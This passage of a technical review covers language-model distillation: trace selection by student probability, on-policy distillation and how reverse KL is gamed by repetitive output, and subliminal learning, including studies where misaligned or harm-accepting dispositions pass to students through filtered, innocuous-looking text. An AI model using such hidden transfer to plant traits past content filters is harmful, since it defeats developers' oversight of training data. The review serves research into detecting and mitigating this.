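The least effective teachers also tended to write text that the students found improbable. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces by GPT-OSS-20B had an average surprisal of 1.36 per token, compared with 0.55 to 0.83 for traces by five other teachers. The student trained on GPT-OSS-20B's traces scored 42.7, nearly 5 points below the next lowest. Luo and colleagues similarly found that traces by QwQ, itself a Qwen model, taught Qwen students much better than Llama students, though they did not measure probabilities.

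The most probable text didn't produce the best student either. Of the six teachers that Yang and colleagues compared in this way, Magistral-Small wrote the most probable traces, and its student scored 47.6. Qwen3-8B's traces were somewhat less probable, with a surprisal of 0.65, but its student scored 52.0.

Yan and colleagues examined which improbable text is worth learning. They had trained students answer test questions, split the answers into sentences, and computed each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. (The measure was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which also works when the models have different vocabularies.) This sorts sentences into four types, a scheme that builds on *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025):

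| Type | Teacher and untrained student | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher sentence | much likelier for the teacher | writes it anyway |
| Student sentence | much likelier for the untrained student | still writes it |
| Shared sentence | about equally likely | about as likely as before |
| Boosted sentence | about equally likely | usually much likelier |

Teacher sentences were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences may have been more common in wrong answers, and the other types were rare and mattered little. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so Yan and colleagues compared sentences at the same position in each answer. They found the same pattern in a student that DeepSeek trained.

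Text with a low probability under the student is therefore not necessarily harmful to train on. A sentence that the teacher gives a high probability is more likely to contain something the student should learn, whereas one that both models give a low probability may just be an accident of sampling. This is only a correlation, however, since students may both write more like their teacher and be right more often on problems that are easy for them.

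### Too long?

Long traces can do harm because a small student trained on them may not stop writing. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a student trained on long traces kept repeating itself and never finished. Students trained on long traces averaged 3,385 tokens per answer, compared with 576 for those trained on short ones. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' puzzles, even the students trained on long traces averaged fewer than 450 tokens, which may be why long traces did no harm there.

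Luo and colleagues tested length more directly by cutting repetition from QwQ's traces. They used a language model to identify repeated solution attempts and checks, then removed the repeats and smoothed the transitions. Trained on the shorter traces, Llama-3.1-70B scored 69.7 on MATH-500 instead of 65.3, and its answers shrank from 12,697 tokens to 2,889. Removing the wrong attempts as well made students slightly worse, so the teacher's mistakes had not caused the harm.

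In *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut each of the teacher's traces at the earliest point where the student judged that it had enough information to solve the problem, then had the student write the rest. They kept the results that reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.8% on four mathematics benchmarks before training, 36.0% after training on full traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 39.6% with this method. The student also assigns a higher probability to its own endings than to the teacher's, so this experiment can't show whether the full traces did worse because of their length or their improbability.

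Length and style also usually change together. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by looking at students' weights. For each of three pairs of models, they blended the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that gives short answers. They used six proportions, which produced teachers whose outputs ranged from long monologues to brief solutions. They then trained students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to learn from each blend, using LoRA so that they could compare the weight changes.

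Students of the teachers that still wrote monologues shared 5 to 8 of their 16 main directions of weight change. In one pair of models, the first step towards the short-answer model halved the length of the solutions, but the teacher still marked off a section for thinking, and students kept about 55% of the shared directions. The next step shortened the solutions by a similar factor, but the teacher almost stopped writing out its thinking, and only 17% of the shared directions remained. The shared directions therefore seem to reflect a way of writing more than length alone. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of models, and words such as "wait" had already become much rarer at the first step.

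When Kim and colleagues removed the shared directions from trained students, these words appeared at most 10% as often as before, and the students wrote short, complete solutions. None of the edits raised average accuracy above that of the untrained students. Training alone lowered students' scores in 41 of 54 teacher-student pairs. Students were more accurate when their teachers wrote shorter solutions, mostly because fewer students reached the output limit before finishing. The short-answer model could solve all the training problems, so students had little to learn from the long traces besides their style.

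These experiments suggest that small students learn poorly from strong teachers more because the teachers' text is improbable and too long than because the students have too few parameters, except perhaps in the very smallest students. Training on traces of several thousand tokens can ruin a small student's answers even if every step is correct.

### Choosing text by the student's own probability

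If training on improbable text hurts the student, a developer could collect several correct solutions to each problem and keep the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) applied this idea to general instructions. One model averaged 35.9 on a set of benchmarks after training on 350,000 answers chosen this way, compared with 33.2 after training on all 1.58 million.

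Zhu and colleagues, who score only the first eight sentences after the student's first error, compared their rule with simpler ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote five corrections for each problem that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong at least once in five attempts. The table gives the student's average over five mathematics benchmarks, with one correct solution per problem in each case:

| Training text | Average score |
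|---|---|
| Solution written without seeing the student's attempt | 75.9 |
| Random correction | 76.6 |
| Correction with the highest average log-probability overall | 77.3 |
| Correction with the highest average log-probability just after the error | 79.0 |

Choosing by the probability of the whole correction gained only 0.7 points over choosing at random, while scoring the passage after the error gained 2.4. For a second student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the gain over random choice was 1.0.

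The danger is that the most probable text is often text from which the student has nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by choosing one of 33 traces for each problem, three from each of their 11 teachers. They compared the most probable trace with the one that had the lowest rank-surprisal ratio, a measure of their own:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(r_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t -\log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

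Here $r_t$ is the token's rank among the student's predictions, with 1 for the most likely token. If every token in a trace has a probability of 0.9 and ranks first, the ratio is 9.5. If every token has a probability of 0.0001 and ranks 500th, the ratio is 10.9. If every token has a probability of 0.05 and ranks third, the ratio is only 1.0. The measure thus favours text that the student is unlikely to write but whose tokens still rank near the top of its predictions.

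| Student | Random trace | Most probable trace | Lowest ratio | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

For four of the five students, choosing the most probable traces worked little better than choosing at random. Choosing the traces with the lowest ratio gained 6 to 8 points over random choice, though it was never much better than using the best single teacher throughout. The ratio's main benefit is that a developer doesn't have to find that teacher by training a student on every teacher's text. When the limit on the rank was 50 instead of 100, the ratio's average correlation with students' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.70. Yang and colleagues have no theory that explains why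 the ratio works.

Zhu and colleagues probably avoided this danger because, when collecting candidates, they left out problems that the student always solved and required every correction to depart from one of the student's errors. Even the most probable correction therefore contained something new.

Yan and colleagues select in nearly the opposite way, preferring solutions with many sentences to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student does. With 50,000 high-temperature solutions, this raised the student's score from 83.1 to 85.0 on AIME 2024 and from 76.1 to 79.2 on AIME 2025, slightly better than training on twice as many randomly chosen solutions. The gains amount to about one problem or less on tests of 30 problems, but the method also helped with a second teacher and in programming. It requires the teacher's probabilities for its own text, which some commercial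 providers supply.

Probability is also only an indirect measure of whether a student can use a solution. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this more directly by giving the student part of a correct trace and counting how often it finishes the problem.

All these methods rely on a check that has already removed the wrong answers. A developer who wants to train a teacher's disposition into a student may have no such check. Suppose the teacher usually asks before deleting a stranger's files but occasionally deletes them without asking, and the student would normally delete them without asking. If the developer keeps the teacher's answers to which the student assigns the highest probability, the training set will consist largely of the teacher's lapses.

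## Letting the student write and the teacher grade

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, so the developer doesn't have to train the student on the teacher's answers. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the method for language models from imitation learning, where an expert labels the situations a learner gets into. Later studies often start from the simple version in Thinking Machines' October 2025 post, *On-Policy Distillation*. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the released models whose developers have used the method.

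### One training step

The student first samples an answer to a prompt. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token of that answer, which takes only one pass because the text already exists. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the token's reward, or advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer up to that point. The advantage is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it gives a lower one. Training multiplies each token's usual SFT update by its advantage, so an advantage of −2 makes the update twice as large and lowers the token's probability instead of raising it. The average of $-A_t$ over the tokens the student might sample is the reverse KL divergence, so these updates lower reverse KL on text the student wrote.

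Thinking Machines compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games and learning only who won. SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice never reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the learner's own moves.

Training with these grades takes little compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers showing that a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

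The method also seems to remove the problem of improbable text. At a given position, a token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.001 might appear every time in the teacher's answers, but only about once in a thousand times in the student's own. The student also learns to continue from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour.

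### Tokens that never come up

The student can only get a grade for what it writes. Suppose it gives the four tokens from the earlier examples their usual probabilities, while the teacher strongly prefers D. The last column of the table gives the average change in each logit for a step of size 1, taken over all the tokens that the student might sample:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if sampled | Average change in logit |
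|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | −3.81 | −0.42 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.08 | +0.13 | +0.24 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | +1.61 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.80 | +4.38 | +0.08 |

D has by far the largest advantage but gains the least, because the student writes it only one time in a hundred. The student writes A nine times out of ten, and training pushes A down. Most of the gain goes to B, which the student already gave about the right probability.

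Even when the student happens to sample an improbable token, the lesson is weak. Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) show that for a small step of size $\eta$, the probability $p$ of the sampled token changes by an amount between

$$\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2$$

This is the SFT result multiplied by the advantage, or $|A|\,p(1-p)^2$. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.001, the advantage is 6.2 and the expression is 0.006. If the student instead gives it one third, the advantage is 0.4 but the expression is 0.06. The improbable token gains about a tenth as much probability when sampled, and the student samples it over 300 times less often.

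Such tokens are common when the two models differ a lot. Yu and colleagues found that, for tokens to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student a low one, the student's median probability was 0.0002. When the student wrote four answers per prompt, 95.5% of these tokens had less than a 1% chance of appearing in any of the four.

Zhang and colleagues measure the problem by the student's coverage. They take the teacher's most likely tokens, using as few as needed to reach a total probability of at least 90%, and add up the probabilities the student gives those tokens. In the example, the tokens are D and C, so coverage is 0.03.

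They then trained two students with the same 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and checked their predictions on held-out text that the teacher had written. One student, the model from which reinforcement learning had produced the teacher, had high coverage and moved closer to the teacher at nearly every kind of position. The other, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had much lower coverage. It moved further from the teacher at positions where it was confident and had disagreed most, which are much like the confident conflicts that cause trouble in SFT. It improved at other positions with low coverage, but only slightly compared with the size of the disagreement.

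The comparison can't fully separate coverage from ancestry, since the better student was also the teacher's parent. But ancestry seems to matter more than the teacher's strength. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which averaged 13.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, with each of two teachers. With Qwen3-8B-Base, which averaged 31.3%, the student reached 16.3%. It reached 20.0% with a weaker teacher, a copy of itself that had reached 19.1% through reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, but adds that the teacher must also have capabilities new to the student.

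### Lessons that interfere

As in SFT, training on one token also changes the model's predictions for others. For one plain gradient step, the change at position $i$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_S(y_i \mid s_i) \approx \eta A_i \|h_i\|^2 + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} A_j \langle h_i, h_j\rangle$$

where $h_i$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the weights. The first term always follows the teacher's grade for that token. The sum comes from every other token in the batch and can reverse it.

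Zhang and colleagues found that a token's probability often moves against its advantage. When they trained on a single position, the probability moved in the direction of the advantage almost every time. In full batches it did so only about half the time, for every pair of models they tested and regardless of how large the advantage was. The batch as a whole still moves towards the teacher, because the formula implies that the sum of each token's change multiplied by its advantage can't be negative.

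A few tokens can dominate the sum. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly 200 positions in a batch influenced one another during training. At step 100, a single end-of-text token accounted for 32% of all the influence. Its advantage was −22.5, meaning the teacher assigned it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. These shares varied a lot during training. At step 10, the end-of-text token had only 3% of the influence, and a stray fragment of Arabic had 57%. At step 50, no token had more than 12%.

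### Agreeing while repeating itself

The end-of-text token mattered because of a trivial difference in format. Qwen3-1.7B-Base ends its answers with one special token, and Qwen3-8B, which Zhang and colleagues also used as a teacher, ends them with another. Whenever the student produced its own end token, the teacher gave that token an extremely low score, so the student learned not to stop. It almost never sampled the teacher's end token, so it didn't learn to use that one either. Its answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves.

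Meanwhile the two models continued to agree closely on each next token. Zhang and colleagues call this spurious agreement. To confirm the cause, they ran the training again in two ways, once treating the two markers as the same and once ignoring updates on the student's marker:

| Measure | Original | Markers treated as the same | Marker updates ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training answers that reached the length limit | 95% | 25% | 25% |
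| Average length of test answers, in tokens | 7,234 | 3,939 | 3,761 |
| Teacher's probability on tokens in both models' top 16 | 0.988 | 0.989 | about 0.99 |

The last row is nearly the same for the failed run and the successful ones, so a developer who monitored only this measure would have missed the failure.

Agreement remains high because repetition is easy to predict. Yu and colleagues, who call this failure degenerate agreement, found that one student had written "I hope it is correct" 149 times in a row. When they built texts with different numbers of repetitions, 16 repetitions made the divergence between teacher and student 63 times smaller. When the teacher continued a student's loop, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. Reverse KL can therefore be hacked. A low value means that the teacher gives the student's next token a high probability after what the student has already written,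 even if the teacher would never have written that text itself. The same weakness appears in an example from Thinking Machines' own post, in which a student got a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong. The teacher penalized the tokens that started the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong answer, which followed predictably from them.

Some mismatches are less harmful. Zhang and colleagues gave large artificial penalties to five ordinary tokens, including "The" and "So", one at a time. The student stopped using the penalized token, and its accuracy fell only slightly. It could switch to other words that the teacher also accepted, but it still had to end its answers.

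Scoring more tokens at each position didn't prevent the failure. When Zhang and colleagues computed reverse KL over 16 tokens instead of only the sampled one, the student's training answers still grew from about 1,200 tokens to the limit of roughly 4,100. Reverse KL gives little weight to a token to which the student assigns low probability, even when the teacher's score for it is available.

### Teaching the missing tokens

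The usual precaution is to run SFT on the teacher's text first. This makes the teacher's tokens probable enough for the student to sample, so that on-policy distillation can then reinforce them. But it again trains the student on text it finds improbable, so the student risks forgetting and copying only the teacher's style. Agarwal and colleagues also began with SFT, because the teacher's feedback is useful only once the student can write adequate text, but they used human-written summaries in their summarization experiments.

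Zhang and colleagues propose switching to forward KL only where the student needs it. Their method, KL routing, does this when coverage is below 0.2, or when more than 30% of the teacher's probability on its preferred tokens lies on tokens that it finds over six times likelier than the student does. In the four-token example, forward KL would raise D's logit by 0.79 and B's by only 0.01. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems:

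| Student | Start of training | On-policy distillation | With KL routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | base model | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | base model | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | base model | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | after SFT | 20.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | after SFT | 50.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | after SFT | 58.1 | 59.7 |

(The students that started from SFT also had a stronger teacher, which wrote out its reasoning, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable.)

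The gains range from 1.38 to 2.50 points, with at most 7% more training time. Some of the gain for base models probably comes from the end marker. When Zhang and colleagues treated the two markers as the same, the smallest student scored 18.5 on these tests with ordinary on-policy distillation, slightly above its score with routing. But the marker can't explain all the gains, because routing also helped the students that started from SFT, which had already learned the teacher's format.

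Yu and colleagues' method, TIDE (August 2026), trains only where the two models disagree most. At the 20% of positions where the student most underweights the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, it trains directly on the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. At the 20% where the student most overuses a token, it replaces the advantage $a$ with $2(e^{a/2}-1)$, which can't fall below −2. The end marker's advantage of −22.5 would become −2.0.

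With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, ordinary on-policy distillation left the student's average on nine mathematics benchmarks at 6.9%, where it had started. TIDE raised it to 20.3%, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 16.3%. The mismatched end markers in this pair of models may partly explain why the ordinary method did so badly. When the student already resembled its teacher, TIDE reached 46.7%, only one point more than the ordinary method.

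But more supervision isn't always better. Using forward KL at every position did no better than routing. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers teachers and students that split text into tokens differently. Adding a loss for the stretches where the tokens didn't line up lowered accuracy in all 18 settings tested.

### Does the student forget less?

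Training on the student's own text might also protect its other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on other benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

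The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's predictions had moved from their starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. A simple curve based on this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without making wrong ones less likely, preserved its abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning.

An experiment with a small digit network suggests that forgetting depends more on how far the training answers are from the network's own predictions than on who supplies them. The network had to name any even digit if the image showed an even one, and any odd digit if it showed an odd one, so there were many correct ways to label the data. SFT on an arbitrary correct labelling caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but SFT on the correct labelling closest to the network's own predictions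 caused less than either. This fits the evidence that improbable tokens cause much of the forgetting in SFT.

In on-policy distillation, forgetting also depends on the teacher. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics in several ways and tested it on seven other tasks:

| Training | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 51.4 |
| SFT | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 52.1 |
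| On-policy distillation from the SFT model | 44.3 | 47.2 |
| On-policy distillation from the RL model | 45.5 | 52.1 |
| On-policy distillation from Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.6 | 50.3 |

The student that learned from the SFT model wrote all its own training text and still forgot slightly more than its teacher had. When the larger base model was the teacher, the student learned almost no mathematics and got slightly worse at other tasks. Xu and colleagues also found that changes in predictions on the other tasks tracked forgetting more consistently than changes in predictions on the new task, which *RL's Razor* had measured.

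Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on the student's own text when they held everything else fixed. With a low learning rate, scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model wrote the text. With a rate five times higher, scores fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The student's own text helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage often disappeared after further reinforcement learning.

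This finding conflicts with *RL's Razor* less than it seems to. Piskorz and colleagues used teachers from the same family as the students and trained on the teachers' full distributions, which are a gentler target than the single tokens used in SFT. A high learning rate also moves the student further. Both results fit the idea that a student forgets more the further it moves from its starting point, and that training on its own text is one way to limit that movement. Using its own text isn't enough by itself, since Thinking Machines found that ordinary SFT on a model's own answers made it worse at following instructions.

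### Text the student would never write

The student's own text is fairly safe to learn from, but it doesn't contain anything the student would never say. One way around this is to make the teacher's suggestions more familiar to the student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the student as its own teacher, after giving it an example answer to read. In a test with a tool-use dataset, this teacher's predictions were about half as far from the original model's predictions as those of a model trained with SFT on the same examples.

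The method taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. The student answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after SFT. In three other tasks, it also forgot less than with SFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage over SFT for a programming task.

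The student could not answer any of the questions about disasters before training, so it must have learned tokens that it would rarely have sampled. One likely reason is that the method, which Shenfeld and colleagues derived from reverse KL, worked best in practice with forward KL. But on chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter student did worse with the method than with SFT, because it couldn't make good enough use of the examples. It was also hard to use the method to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, which requires text very different from what the model would normally write.

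A student could fail to learn a disposition for the same reason. If it asks before deleting a stranger's files one time in ten, it will ask about six times in 64 attempts, and a careful teacher's scores can make asking more common. If it asks one time in 100,000, the teacher will keep giving deletions low scores, but the student will never try asking. Most of the probability that deletion loses will go to whatever the student was next most likely to do, such as overwriting the files. To learn to ask, the student would first need SFT on examples of asking, or forward KL at the point where the teacher would ask.

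## Dispositions that pass through ordinary text

A student can sometimes pick up a disposition from text that contains no example of it, such as lists of numbers or correct answers to science questions. Filtering such text for harmful content will remove almost nothing.

### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues explain the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers give a model a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might write 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, then use SFT to train a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student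 for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

More serious traits can pass in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that student models became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher. Skills can pass too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model got better at counting letters by training on ordinary answers from a copy of itself that had been trained to count letters.

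Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain the effect. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. The prompts can be unrelated to the trait. The two models' outputs differ only because of the weight change that made the teacher, so a small step towards the teacher's outputs partly follows that change. The theorem is about the direction of the step, and doesn't guarantee that the student's favourite animal will change noticeably.

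The link between owls and particular numbers may be an accident of the weights, or it may depend on meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link that depends on meaning, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

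The result also depends heavily on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3% of the time, while one restricted to the smallest possible LoRA update named it 87% of the time. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened transfer. LoRA partly protected old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, but here it helps transfer a hidden preference. Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on weight changes favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the numbers.

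Students often acquire a trait that differs somewhat from their teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". They compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 cases. An answer other than the teacher's gained most in 75% of cases, and the teacher's own answer gained most in 25%, compared with about 3% expected by chance. If values transfer in the same way, a careful teacher's student might become timid instead of careful.

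### Teachers with different weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, which fits their theorem. Tang and colleagues tested whether transfer requires shared starting weights. They used small models, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters, and trained students under many settings. Each student had a matched control trained on numbers from a model without the preference. These controls are essential because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probability of naming an animal can drift during fine-tuning even when the data carry no preference.

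| Teacher and student | Qualifying runs | Median gain in qualifying runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
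| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A run qualifies if the student gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control does. The gain is the student's probability minus that of its own control. The medians include only qualifying runs. Over 80% of the runs for Pythia models with different initial weights didn't qualify, so a typical run probably gained less than the medians in the table. But many more runs qualified than would by chance. When both initial weights and data order differed, 5,010 runs qualified, while chance would rarely produce more than 586.

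Transfer therefore does not require shared weights, but it is far stronger with them. Pythia's best results across models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may not reflect normal practice.

In these small models, part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began with each number, then drew new sequences at random with the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. In larger models, earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect, so the order or context seems to matter more there.

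Preferences pass between different models more easily through prose than through numbers, perhaps because prose can carry meaning. In experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a hidden fondness for the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and filters remove answers that refer to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the fondness. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of it in the text, so this transfer may be less mysterious than transfer through numbers.

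### Two teachers with the same right answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to how developers distil models. They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing to risk harming people for the sake of a goal and one less willing. Both trained on the same 22 scenarios, but with opposite endings. In one scenario, where a change carries a 2% chance of injury, the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead and the harm-avoiding teacher learned to wait until the risk was gone. During training, they also pushed each teacher's internal activations towards the opposite of the ending it was learning, so that the disposition would hold up under pressure.

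They measured the disposition with ManagerBench, in which an AI agent chooses between pursuing its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The harm-accepting teacher had changed much more from the original than the harm-avoiding one. Neither teacher's general ability changed significantly.

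All the teachers then answered science, mathematics and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept about 6,900 questions that every version had answered correctly, and used one correct answer per question from each teacher. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Three smaller models trained on them with ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-7B is an older relative of the teachers, and the other two come from different families. The table shows how often each student avoided harm on ManagerBench:

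| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The teachers differ by 31.4 points, so the Qwen2.5 students reproduced most of the difference. Two more runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. The first runs gave larger gaps than these, but the effect held across seeds.

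Two students of the harm-accepting teacher, Ministral and Granite, became slightly more careful than they had been before training, though this still moved Ministral closer to its teacher. The original teacher's answers raised students' harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points, either because the students picked up its disposition or because its answers improved their reasoning in general. The comparison between the two altered teachers is easier to interpret, because their students trained on the same questions with equally correct answers.

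The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more cautious when only property was at risk. The Granite student pursued its goal in 94.7% of these cases before training and 81.7% afterwards. The students had therefore learned to trade off goals and risks differently, not only to show greater concern for people.

In one scenario, a delivery company can choose routes that would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed similar advantages and risks, but the harm-accepting teacher's student chose the faster routes and pointed out that leading companies had done the same, while the harm-avoiding teacher's student put preventing injuries first. Their training text contained no such choices, so this difference is closer to a transferred value than the low toxicity that Gudibande and colleagues' models copied from ChatGPT.

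The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers differed by 26.8 points, but their Qwen2.5 students differed by 13.6 points, their Ministral students by 6.0 and their Granite students by 0.3. Tang and Yen did not establish why.

Students' refusals of openly harmful requests did not consistently follow their teacher's either. The two teachers refused such requests about equally often and so had little difference to pass on, which leaves open whether refusal can pass through ordinary answers. In a test of tool use, students of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher chose a harmful tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding one when the tool's name made the harm obvious. The results were less consistent when the name sounded harmless.

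### The few tokens on which teachers differ

While studying number sequences, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found tokens that may carry these dispositions. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes their finding that teachers with different preferences write nearly identical sequences if they always choose their most likely token. The sequences differ only at scattered tokens, called divergence tokens. Excluding these from the student's loss largely stops the transfer.

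Weckbecker and colleagues tested this with three other models. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the number data and were the best overall predictor of which tokens carried the preference, but they don't fully explain the transfer. For a teacher model that preferred dogs, another method selected a tenth of the tokens. Training on this tenth produced as much transfer as training on the full dataset, though it included only a fifth of the divergence tokens.

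In the imprinting study, a position counts as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the text would choose the token there and the other teacher would choose a different one. Only about 2% of positions qualify. Tang and Yen trained new students with these positions left out of the loss, and others with the same number of random positions left out:

| Student | Gap with nothing left out | Gap without random positions | Gap without divergence tokens |
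|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

This removed 28% of the gap for Qwen2.5 and 64% for Granite compared with leaving out random positions, and had no significant effect on accuracy. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5 because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of only 18.7 points. Granite's gap of 9.5 points is well below the smallest gap in its ordinary runs.

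The most common divergence tokens are punctuation, formatting and words such as "the". Some words diverge mainly for one teacher, such as "spread" and "round" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. Each of these also appears in the endings its teacher was trained on, for example in *rounding* a risk down or *holding* a change. Some of the signal may therefore be vocabulary the teachers picked up in training. A model that was careful for other reasons might not diverge on the same words.

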